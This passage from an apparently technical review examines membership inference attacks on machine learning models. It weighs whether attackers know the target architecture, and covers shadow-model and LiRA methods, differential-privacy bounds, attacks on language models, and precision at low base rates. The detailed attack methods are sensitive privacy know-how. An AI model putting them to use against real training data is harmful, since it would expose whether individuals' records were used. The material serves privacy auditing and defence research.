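Kerckhoffs's argument also does not justify giving the attacker every advantage. In the tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, for example, the "strong yet realistic" attacker knows roughly how the developer built the target but still has to set thresholds without its membership labels, which the attack is supposed to discover. In the "full auxiliary-knowledge" setting that *ImpMIA* (2025) describes as common, the attacker also has a pool of records and knows what proportion of them are members, often half. That proportion is not part of the model's design, so Kerckhoffs's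 argument gives no reason to assume that an attacker knows it.

### Architectures are easy to guess and hard to hide

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defends the assumption unusually explicitly. It argues that many organisations use standard architectures, such as the image networks ResNet and VGG, which an informed attacker could easily guess. It adds that security should depend on keeping data or keys secret rather than the algorithm.

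The guessing argument is more convincing for the type of network than for its exact dimensions. An outsider might well guess that a hospital used a fully connected network, but would be less likely to guess the number and width of its layers. The study's fully connected targets for shopping and hospital records had between one and four layers of various widths, chosen with the help of an automated search.

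Architectures can also leak. Every engineer who works on a model knows its design, including those who later join another company. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that an insider can leak a whole model, and that someone who owns a device running the model can reverse-engineer the software. Either would give the attacker the weights as well, so a developer might face a worse attacker than one who knows only the architecture.

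### Separating the effect of a defence from the effect of a bad guess

Copying the target's architecture also helps researchers measure how much a defence reduces leakage, whether or not a real attacker would know it. If the shadow models have a different structure, the attack may fail for that reason alone, and the researcher would wrongly credit the defence. The unlearning study gives this as one of its reasons for using matching architectures.

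Suppose an attack with matching shadow models finds 8% of an undefended model's members at a 0.1% FPR. The developer then adds a defence that requires a different network. The attack now finds 6% with new shadow models that match this network, but 2% with the old ones. A tester who used the old ones would report that the defence had removed three-quarters of the leakage, when it had removed only one-quarter.

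Defences sometimes require different networks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared five defences on CIFAR-10. Four used the same network, but the fifth was not accurate enough with it and needed a ResNet-18. For each defence, they trained 64 models and attacked each one in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. The shadow models therefore always matched their target, and there was no need to train a separate set, which may be another reason why matching is so common.

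An attacker who matches the target's architecture also needs to adapt the attack to the defence. One of the five defences, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Standard LiRA, which relies on confidence, found only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% FPR. Aerni and colleagues then designed an attack that instead checks which of 18 altered copies of an image the model classifies correctly, and it found almost three times as many members.

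The same concern applies to unlearning. In one test on CIFAR-10, the study's simplest unlearning method lowered the attack's accuracy on the records to be forgotten from 82.8% to 77% but hardly changed it on the other training records. An attacker who knew about the unlearning could apply it to the shadow models too. If a tester does not do this, part of any fall in accuracy may occur because the shadow models no longer resemble the target, even though the architectures match.

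### The link with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits every attacker, whatever the attacker knows. Developers usually obtain it with DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is:

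P(model in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained without it) + δ

The same holds with the two datasets swapped. A limit on membership inference follows in three steps.

1. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability of getting such a model is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it was not. Therefore TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ.

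2. Now let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "non-member", and swap the datasets. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·(1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − FPR).

3. Both limits apply, so the lower one counts:

TPR ≤ min(e^ε·FPR + δ, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − FPR))

The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker decides, so the limit covers an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and every other training record. The noise must be secret, but this is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because the training procedure draws new noise each time and the distribution it comes from can be public. Aerni and colleagues point out that the guarantee also applies to each record separately, so it protects the most exposed person as well as the average one.

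The table gives the limit at an FPR of 0.1% with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

With ε = 1, even a perfectly informed attacker can find hardly more members than by guessing, which would find 0.1%. With ε = 8, the first formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all, and the second gives 99.97%. The guarantee would then permit an attack that finds nearly every member. (It is still useful at stricter thresholds: at an FPR of 0.001%, the limit for ε = 8 is about 3%.)

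Real attacks fall far short of the limit for ε = 8. When Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, none of their versions of LiRA came close to it. They also note that a single pair of ε and δ values does not give the tightest limit, because the same training run satisfies many pairs. For example, if a system adds Gaussian noise once to a single release, the outcomes with and without the record are two Gaussians of equal variance, and the earlier formula TPR = Φ(d − 3.09) applies. A guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 then corresponds to d of about 1.67, which limits the TPR to about 8%. Testers should therefore compute the limit from all the pairs before concluding that a guarantee is worthless.

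Some privacy guarantees are too weak to be useful. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, which left ε above 100 million. Yet in their tests on especially vulnerable images, attacks on the other defences of similar accuracy had a true-positive rate at least 5.5 times higher at a 0.1% false-positive rate. No theorem explains DP-SGD's advantage, so the only evidence for it is the attack results. Supporters of the known-architecture assumption can reasonably argue that attack results used in place of a guarantee against every attacker should at least not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the architecture.

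Testers can also use the formula in reverse to check a claimed guarantee. Apart from sampling error, LiRA could not reach its TPR of 8.4% at a 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 if the training procedure had δ = 0.00001 and ε below ln(0.08399/0.001), or about 4.4. If a developer had claimed ε = 3 at that δ, the result would show that the claim was wrong. A handicapped attack with a TPR of 1% at the same FPR would rule out only values below 2.3, so testers would miss the false claim.

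### Why the result is not an upper bound

The unlearning study describes its known-architecture test as giving a "more robust upper bound" on the risk, which is too strong. A measured attack shows that at least a certain amount of information leaks, so Zarifzadeh and colleagues define an attack's ROC curve as a lower bound on leakage. The original shadow-model attack and LiRA both used the target's architecture on CIFAR-10, yet LiRA found 28 times as many members at a 0.1% FPR, so the earlier result was not an upper bound.

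The unlearning study used five shadow models and a general-purpose attack classifier, and measured accuracy. It deliberately overtrained its target models until they were about 30 percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data. This overtraining makes the test severe in one respect, but a stronger attack could still find more leakage in the same models.

Access to the weights usually adds little to an attack, but Aerni and colleagues found an exception in the defence that used a ResNet-18. That defence first trains most of the network on unlabelled images, then adds a simple classifier on top. An attack on the inner network's outputs, which a black-box attacker cannot see, found three times as many members as standard LiRA did using the classifier's outputs.

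Attackers may also know more about the population than current attacks can use. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) studied a simple case in which an algorithm publishes the average of n records plus noise. They proved that an attacker may need on the order of n + n²ρ² sample records, where ρ measures the noise, to match one who knows the population perfectly. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 251,000 records, ignoring constant factors. Shadow-model attacks typically use between n and 2n, and more would not help because these attacks use the records only to set thresholds. The proof covers averages and not neural networks, but it suggests that tests may understate the risk from an attacker with plenty of data about the population.

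Finally, a low average success rate can hide a severe leak, as Knolle and colleagues found with medical data. Aerni and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10, where they trained 20,000 models to measure the risk to each image. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA found about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time when that image was a member.

An attack that does poorly with a known architecture therefore does not prove that a model is safe. Supporters of the assumption reply that a poor result with an unknown architecture proves even less, since the attack might have failed only because the attacker guessed the architecture wrong. An attacker who knows the architecture can ignore it and act like an uninformed one, so the best informed attack is at least as good as the best uninformed attack. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue in their 2019 guide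 to adversarial examples that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but that the reverse does not follow.

This reply is sound for the best possible attacks, but researchers can only run particular ones. Rahmani and colleagues found that copying the target's training recipe can even weaken an attack. A tester who wants to measure the worst case should therefore run several attacks, including some that use only part of the available knowledge, and report the strongest result. Aerni and colleagues did this on a small scale by trying several versions of LiRA against each defence and reporting the highest TPR.

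## The case that the exact architecture hardly matters

Some researchers think attackers rarely need to know the target's exact architecture, because almost any model makes more confident predictions on the records it was trained on. An attacker who has learned to recognize this pattern in one model may therefore recognize it in another. If they are right, tests that copy the target's architecture don't exaggerate the risk much, and keeping an architecture secret provides almost no protection.

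### Attacks on services that hid their models

Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained on two commercial services, Google's Prediction API and Amazon ML. Google's customers uploaded data and received a model they could query, with no settings to choose. Amazon ML let customers set the number of passes over the data and the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Shokri and colleagues trained the shadow models on the same service as the target, so they could reproduce the target's training process without knowing its architecture.

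In their main test, each record showed which of 600 products a shopper had bought, and the model had to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The target trained on 10,000 records, and the attacker trained 20 shadow models. For the median class, precision was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's with default settings. With more passes and stronger regularization, it was 84% against Amazon's. The attack found nearly all the members in each case. (The paper's introduction calls the 94% and 74% figures accuracy, but its detailed results give them as precision.)

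These attacks also made many false accusations. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the false positive rate follows from precision and recall:

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Across all classes, the attack on Google's model had a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 99.4%, which gives an FPR of about 7%. For the median class of Amazon's default model, the FPR was about 35%. An attacker who tolerates an FPR of only 0.1% could not use either attack without modifying it.

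The attack also failed on models that had hardly overfitted. The table shows results for some of the Google-trained targets.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
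| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| People's movements, 30 classes | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

These experiments show that an attacker who can use the target's training service does not have to know the architecture. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the shadow models have a different architecture, because a service may well build the same type of model each time. According to Amazon's current documentation, Amazon ML uses multinomial logistic regression for every task with more than two classes. If it already did so in 2016, the Amazon shadow models were the same type of model as their target.

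Attackers can no longer repeat either experiment on the original services. Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018, and according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon ML no longer accepts new users.

### One shadow model with the wrong settings

Salem and colleagues tested mismatched shadow models directly. They first simplified the attack to one shadow model and one attack classifier. The classifier receives only the target's three highest confidence values, sorted from high to low, without class names. It therefore learns one rule for all records, such as how far the highest value tends to exceed the others when a record is a member.

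The simplified attack needed only one shadow model. On CIFAR-100, it had a precision and recall of 0.95, while the original version, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had 0.95 and 0.94. Using up to 10 shadow models in the simplified attack made no significant difference. Unlike LiRA, which needs many outputs for each record, this attack learns a general rule from examples, and a single shadow model supplies thousands of them.

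Salem and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows the target is a neural network but not its details. The target was a fully connected network for the 100-class purchase data, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They halved the shadow model's batch size, number of hidden units and regularization together, and then doubled all three. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula above.

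| Shadow model | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings as the target | 0.89 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Halved settings | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Doubled settings | 0.82 | 0.80 | 18% |

Salem and colleagues concluded that an attacker without this knowledge can still do well. Their conclusion is reasonable for precision and recall, although doubling the settings raised the number of false accusations by about two-thirds. Elsewhere in the paper, the matched attack on this kind of target has a precision of 0.86, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much. The change in architecture was also small, since it affected only the number of hidden units, and both shadow models still had a single hidden layer.

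### Combining several types of model

Salem and colleagues also tried shadow models of a completely different type from the target, such as a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees) used to attack an image network. They called the results "not very promising" but gave no figures.

They therefore developed the "combining attack", which spares the attacker from having to guess the right type:

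1. The attacker trains one model of each plausible type on the same data. Salem and colleagues used a fully connected network, a random forest of 1,000 trees and a logistic regression, which is a simple model that adds up weighted features.

2. The attacker queries all three with records they trained on and records they did not, and labels each output "member" or "non-member".

3. The attacker pools the outputs and trains one attack classifier on them. Each record appears three times in the pool, once for each type of model.

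4. The attacker passes the target's output for the record of interest to this classifier, without trying to work out what type of model the target is.

The attacker therefore doesn't have to identify the target's design, which would be necessary with a separate set of shadow models for each design. Salem and colleagues used the same purchase data to compare the combining attack with one that used a single shadow model of the target's type.

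| Target | Precision, known type | Precision, combining attack | Recall, known type | Recall, combining attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fully connected network | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The combining attack did as well as the matched one on two of the three targets. Against the random forest, its false positive rate was about 6%, while the matched attack's was almost zero. Random forests may reveal members through a pattern that is nearly unmistakable on its own but overlaps with the other models' outputs for non-members. A single classifier for all three types would then have to trade accuracy on one type for accuracy on another.

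The attack also assumes that one of the attacker's models is the same type as the target. Salem and colleagues state this assumption, and it held for every target in the table. The results therefore support the claim that an attacker can cover a short list of possible types with little effort, but they do not show that the attack works on a type missing from the list.

Other researchers had more success with shadow models of the wrong type. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) used shadow models of four types to attack a decision tree trained on purchase data with 20 classes. It found that attacks carried over between types as long as the models were trained on the same dataset. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) tested the same kind of target and concluded that an attacker "does not always need to know the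 exact target model configuration". Both papers measured accuracy, so neither shows whether an attacker could make accusations of membership with very few errors.

### Unrelated data and no shadow model at all

If the sign of membership is general, the shadow model might not need to do the same task as the target. Salem and colleagues tested this by training a shadow model on one dataset and using it to attack a target trained on another. With a shadow model that classified newsgroup posts, they attacked a CIFAR-100 image classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93, almost as good as with one trained on CIFAR-100 images. Unrelated data sometimes worked better. A target trained on newsgroup posts was easier to attack with a shadow model trained on purchase records (precision 0.93, recall 0.92) than with one trained on other newsgroup posts (0.88 and 0.86).

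Some of these attacks also used shadow models with a different architecture from the target's, because the text models were fully connected networks and the image models were convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. These attacks worked even though random forests had failed as shadow models for neural networks. This is probably because both kinds of network turn their scores into probabilities in the same way, and training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 100%. A random forest gets its probabilities from the votes of its trees.

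The approach did not work for every pair of datasets. When Salem and colleagues plotted the three highest confidence values for CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts, members of both datasets clustered together, apart from the non-members. For handwritten digits and the 10-class purchase data, there were no clear clusters, and the attack failed. On Google's service, the attack on a purchase model reached a precision of 0.80 with a shadow model trained on people's movements, compared with 0.90 with one trained on purchase data.

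A general rule avoids the need for similar data by ignoring how hard each record is to classify. Attacks that account for this difficulty can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), the attacker had training data for every class except the one under attack. The 16 shadow models gave almost no confidence to the missing class, so any confidence from the target looked like a sign of membership. Offline LiRA then did no better than a simple attack with one threshold for all classes.

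Salem and colleagues finally dropped the shadow model. This attacker declares a record a member if the target's highest confidence value for it exceeds a threshold, and uses only that value. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets. Precision and recall were only slightly lower than with shadow models on most of them, though the attack did poorly on the 10-class purchase data.

To set the threshold, the attacker queries the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images made of random pixels, and treats them as non-members. Salem and colleagues found that a threshold that 10% of these inputs exceeded usually worked well. But if the random inputs behave like non-members, this threshold gives an FPR of about 10%. A threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% would depend on a single random input.

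Attacks that need no shadow model tend to be weakest when few false positives are allowed, as the simple loss attack was. This weakens what seems to be the best evidence that architecture is irrelevant, which is that these attacks have no shadow architecture to get wrong. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) tested the loss attack on another CIFAR-10 network and found an AUC of 0.61, but at low false positive rates the attack again did hardly better than guessing.

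### Overfitted targets made the attacks easy

Many of the targets in these experiments had memorized their training data to a degree that few developers would accept. Salem and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier correctly classified essentially all of its training images but only 22% of new ones. An attacker could guess that every correctly classified image was a training image and be wrong about only 22% of the new images, for an overall accuracy of 89%. The actual attack was about 95% accurate, so the shadow model's architecture could affect only the last few percentage points.

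The attack weakened sharply when Salem and colleagues reduced the overfitting with dropout, which randomly disables connections in the network during training. They also applied dropout to the attacker's shadow model. Precision and recall on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.95 to about 0.6, while the target's accuracy on new images fell by only one point. On census records, where the gap in accuracy between training and new data was 2 points, the attack was no better than guessing. Salem and colleagues did not repeat the mismatch tests on the targets with dropout, so their results don't show whether architecture matters more when the target overfits less.

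Later work with modern image networks has the same limitation. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) tested four common networks on several datasets and called the assumption of matching architectures "unnecessary". In one test, the target was a ResNet-34 trained on photographs of 20 kinds of scene. The attack was right 95.4% of the time when the shadow model was also a ResNet-34, and 94.7% of the time when it was a ResNet-18, a shallower version of the same network.

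Training settings mattered just as little in experiments by He and colleagues. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack was right 85.0% of the time with the target's learning rate and 85.2% with one a hundred times smaller. With shadow data from an internet image search, every attack they tried against CIFAR-100 targets was right more than 95% of the time, even when the shadow and target networks differed.

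But the targets classified 100% of their training images correctly and, on average, only 32.5% of new CIFAR-100 images. Guessing that an image was in the training set if the target classified it correctly, and not otherwise, was right 83.8% of the time. He and colleagues ran the mismatch tests on networks trained without data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with augmentation, the best attack's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 59.9%, and the networks themselves became more accurate.

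Small differences in accuracy can also matter to a cautious attacker. Falling from 95.4% to 94.7% means seven more mistakes in every 1,000 answers. If half of the records are non-members and all seven mistakes are false accusations, the false positive rate rises by 1.4 percentage points, which is 14 times a limit of 0.1%, but it doesn't change if all seven are missed members. Later mismatch tests at low false positive rates are therefore a better guide.

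### A classifier trained only on transformers

Recent work on language models provides stronger evidence for a general signal, because it covers low false positive rates and architectures that the attack classifier was not trained on. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on transformers and applied it to Mamba, RWKV and RecurrentGemma. Transformers, which most language models use, compare each token (a word or part of a word) directly with earlier ones. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the earlier text, and RecurrentGemma combines such a summary with direct comparison of nearby tokens.

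The attack looks for texts that a developer used to fine-tune an existing model:

1. The researchers fine-tuned 10 transformers on three collections of text, which gave them 30 models whose training texts they knew.

2. For each text, they queried the fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. At every token they recorded 154 numbers, including how well each model predicted the token and how far their predictions differed.

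3. They trained a small classifier to distinguish members from non-members using these numbers.

4. They applied the classifier, without retraining it, to seven other transformers and the three models from other families, each fine-tuned on four new datasets.

The table gives the averages. The last column is for EZ-MIA, an earlier attack that uses a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier.

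| Target | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | EZ-MIA: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven transformers | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mamba | 0.963 | 56.9% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RWKV-4 | 0.972 | 59.3% | 29.2% | 27.7% |
| RecurrentGemma | 0.936 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |

The classifier did at least about as well on the new families as on unfamiliar transformers. EZ-MIA also did well on the new families, so the signal does not depend on the trained classifier. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between datasets. Against Mamba at a 0.1% false positive rate, the classifier found 58.2% of members in one collection of news articles, XSum, and only 1.8% in another, AG News.

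The scores may be high partly because the non-transformers were easier targets. The researchers updated all of the non-transformers' weights during fine-tuning, but for three of the seven test transformers they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they compared the non-transformers only with fully fine-tuned transformers of similar size, the difference in AUC shrank from 4.9 points to 4.3, so LoRA accounts for little of the difference.

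Variety in the training models was essential. With 18,000 examples from a single model and dataset, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on new examples from the same source but 0.796 on other models and datasets. With the same number of examples spread over all 30 combinations, the AUCs were 0.862 and 0.860. A classifier trained on one model apparently learns many peculiarities of that model that don't carry over to others. The combining attack also used a variety of models, but they always included the target's type. Ilić and colleagues show that variety within one family can be enough for an attack to work on another.

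Their attacker still needs to know the target's architecture, though, even without having to train shadow models of it. The method compares the target with the pretrained model it came from, so the attacker has to identify that model and obtain a copy. The copy plays a similar role to an OUT model in LiRA, because it shows how predictable a text was before fine-tuning. The numbers comparing the two models contributed most to the classifier's success in all four families.

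The attacker also needs the target's scores for every token in its vocabulary at each position. Ilić and colleagues say these requirements limit the attack to models with published weights, so it doesn't affect closed commercial services. They tested only fine-tuning, with three passes over the data, and not the much larger pretraining stage. The attack was weaker when the pretrained model had probably already seen the fine-tuning texts. For example, the AUC was 0.781 against Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

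### Shadow models for diffusion language models

Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, used shadow models against a language model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The attack hides between 5% and 50% of a text's tokens and measures the target's loss in reconstructing them. It combines these losses with measurements from inside the network to give 46 numbers per text.

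The attacker fine-tunes three shadow models and trains a classifier on their outputs. Shailesh K compared this classifier with one trained on confirmed members and non-members of the target's training data, which a real attacker would not have.

| Measure, averaged over six kinds of text | Classifier trained on the target's own data | Classifier trained on shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.858 |
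| TPR at 1% FPR | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.9% | 6.6% |

Shailesh K describes the shadow attack as nearly as effective as the other classifier, which is true of the AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1% it lost about 40% of the members that the other classifier found. The figures at that FPR are rough, because the paper describes test sets of 300 non-members for each kind of text, and one false accusation among 300 is an FPR of 0.33%.

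The experiment did not involve an architecture mismatch, because the attacker copied the target's architecture and fine-tuning recipe. The attacker also needed the target's weights to take the internal measurements. The paper describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated subjects, but the data included all six kinds of text used in the test. The loss at low false positive rates therefore occurred under conditions that favoured the attacker.

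The experiment does help show which signals are general. The shadow attack still had an AUC of 0.843 when it used only eight measurements of the model's predictions for the hidden words. When it used only measurements of attention, the mechanism that determines which words the network relates to one another, the AUC was 0.525, barely better than guessing. Shailesh K attributes this to attention patterns that are specific to each kind of text. The shadow models had the same architecture as the target, so matching the architecture was not enough to make the attention signals carry over.

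## The case that the assumption overstates the real risk

Some researchers accept copying the target's architecture in a worst-case test, but object to treating the result as the risk from an actual outsider. They argue that outsiders seldom know how a company built its model, often cannot afford to copy it, and lack several other advantages that attackers usually have in tests. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues warn that developers who overestimate the risk may adopt defences that make their models less accurate. They add that in medicine, even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences.

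### Secrecy and cost

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, give two reasons why shadow-model attacks are impractical against large models. The first is cost. An attacker has to train dozens or hundreds of models like the target, and so may spend hundreds of times as much on computing as the developer did. If a model cost $1 million to train, 64 shadow models would cost about $64 million. The researchers think attacks would do the most damage against widely used commercial models, which are also the most expensive to copy.

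Their second reason is that companies do not publish many details of how they build and train large commercial models, so an attacker may not know how complex the shadow models need to be. This matters because LiRA works well when the shadow models are at least as complex as the target, and much less well when they are simpler.

Jebreel and colleagues connect the cost argument to EU data protection law, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as their cost and the time they take. They regard an attack as disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target, and rate 8 of the 13 attacks they reviewed as high-cost.

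This rating compares the computing an attack needs with the computing needed to train the target, which can be misleading for small models. Any attack that trains two or more extra models counts as high-cost, however little computing each one takes. Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 takes 256 times the developer's effort, but that is only about a day of computing, which many attackers could manage. The argument that attacks need too much computing is therefore convincing for a large commercial model and weak for a small classifier that a hospital has trained on its own patients' data.

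### Several advantages at once

Knowing the architecture is one of several advantages that a typical LiRA test gives the attacker.

| Advantage | In a typical test | For an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Shadow models copy it exactly | Often unpublished, though sometimes easy to guess |
| Hyperparameters | Shadow models use the same ones | Usually unpublished |
| Data | Shadow models train on records from the same collection | Similar records may be private |
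| Threshold | The tester sets it using the target's known members and non-members | The attacker does not know who the members are |
| Share of members | Half of the records tested | Often a small minority |

The targets may also be unusually easy to attack. Jebreel and colleagues point out that researchers often train the target on only half of the data and keep the rest for shadow models, which increases overfitting. They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and could compare the target's accuracy on training and new data in 37 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 27 of those 37. Only seven targets had both a gap of 10 points or less and an accuracy within 5% of the best published result.

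Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, measured the threshold advantage by running the same attacks in two ways. In "audit mode", the tester uses the true membership labels to choose the attack's settings, which are mostly thresholds. In "attack mode", the attacker must choose them using five shadow models. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74.2% in audit mode to 67.5% in attack mode. RMIA's accuracy fell by only one percentage point against that network, but by five against a small transformer. These accuracies were measured on equal numbers of members and non-members, and LiRA needs far more than five shadow models to work well, so they are weak evidence of how LiRA performs at low false positive rates.

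Tests usually give the attacker these advantages together, so a researcher who removes several of them and sees the attack weaken cannot attribute the change specifically to the loss of knowledge about the architecture.

### What happens when few people are members

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, and the attacker tests 100,000 records.

| Share of members | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Precision |
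|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 840 | 90 | 90% |
| 1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | about 8 | about 100 | 8% |

These figures come from the precision formula given earlier. The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of membership after a positive result = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

Here the true-positive rate is 84 times the false-positive rate. If 1% of the records are members, the odds that a record is a member are 1 to 99 before the test. A positive result raises them to 84 to 99, a probability of 46%.

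Rezaei and Liu (2020) raised this problem before LiRA, in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. They attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier and varied only the ratio of members to non-members in the test. Precision was 87% with five members for every non-member, the ratio of training to test images in the standard dataset. It fell to 58% with equal numbers and to 21% with five non-members for every member. The attack wrongly flagged about 64% of non-members as members each time, which is not apparent from the 87% figure.

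How much this matters depends on what the attacker already knows. A random member of the public is unlikely to be in a hospital's training data. But if the attacker knows that someone was a patient there, and the hospital trained its model on half of its patients, that person has a 50% chance of being in the data. An inference that is right 46% of the time can also do harm, because the person is then 46 times as likely to be a member as before the attack. An insurer might act on that, although Jebreel and colleagues would not call the inference reliable, since they require 95% precision.

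An attacker can also raise precision by labelling fewer records as members. LiRA found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.001%, so TPR / FPR was 2,200, and precision would be about 96% even if only 1% of the records were members. Jebreel and colleagues count this among the 16 of their 61 combinations that are reliable when one record in ten is a member. For some of the others, the original papers did not report enough to tell. However, the attacker has to find a threshold that only one non-member in 100,000 exceeds, without knowing which records are non-members.

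### Why the threshold depends on the architecture

An outsider usually has to set the threshold from the shadow models' scores, so a wrong architecture can put it in the wrong place. This can matter a lot when members are rare. In the earlier example of offline LiRA, with an intended FPR of 0.1%, accurate shadow models give a precision of about 58% if 1% of the records are members. Shadow models that are too weak reduce precision to about 20%, while ones that are too strong raise it to about 90% but reduce the share of members found from 14% to 1.8%. Tests that set the threshold on the target's own records do not measure this effect.

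### LiRA against well-trained targets

Jebreel and Sánchez removed several of the attacker's advantages and measured how much LiRA's performance fell. They used the two CIFAR datasets, photographs of German traffic signs, and shopping records. For each dataset and training method, they trained 256 models and attacked each one, using the others as shadow models.

They trained the targets in up to three ways. The first, conventional method followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied changes to the training images and more dropout. The third combined such measures with transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large collection of other images.

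The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for whichever version of LiRA did best. The testers still set the thresholds on the target here, so the differences come from how they trained the models.

| Data | Conventional training | Stronger measures against overfitting | Transfer learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% | not tested | 0.2% |
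| Shopping records | 4.5% | 0.8% | not tested |

The drops are large, but on CIFAR-10 they are smaller than the paper's headline figures, which cover only one version of LiRA. An attacker could switch to the version that estimates a single variance for all records, which did better against the well-trained CIFAR-10 targets.

On CIFAR-100, transfer learning also raised accuracy on new images from 69.3% to 83.6%. Used alone, the measures against overfitting lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on the shopping records. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that the models most vulnerable to LiRA are the least suitable for sensitive uses. They acknowledge that scarce or unbalanced data can bring the vulnerability back, which matters for rare diseases, where a developer may have data from few patients.

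They then set the thresholds using only the shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Target's training | Variance in LiRA | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Separate for each record | 4.0% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| Conventional | Shared | 2.9% | 0.002% | 99% | 93% |
| Against overfitting | Separate for each record | 0.2% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
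| Against overfitting | Shared | 0.6% | 0.002% | 97% | 80% |
| Transfer learning as well | Separate for each record | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |
| Transfer learning as well | Shared | 0.08% | 0.002% | 84% | 59% |

(Each figure is an average over the 256 targets, so the precision does not follow from the average TPR and FPR.)

When the testers set the threshold on the target instead, precision was 100% in every row, but the way they set it ensured this result. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of one image, so the testers in effect placed the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member.

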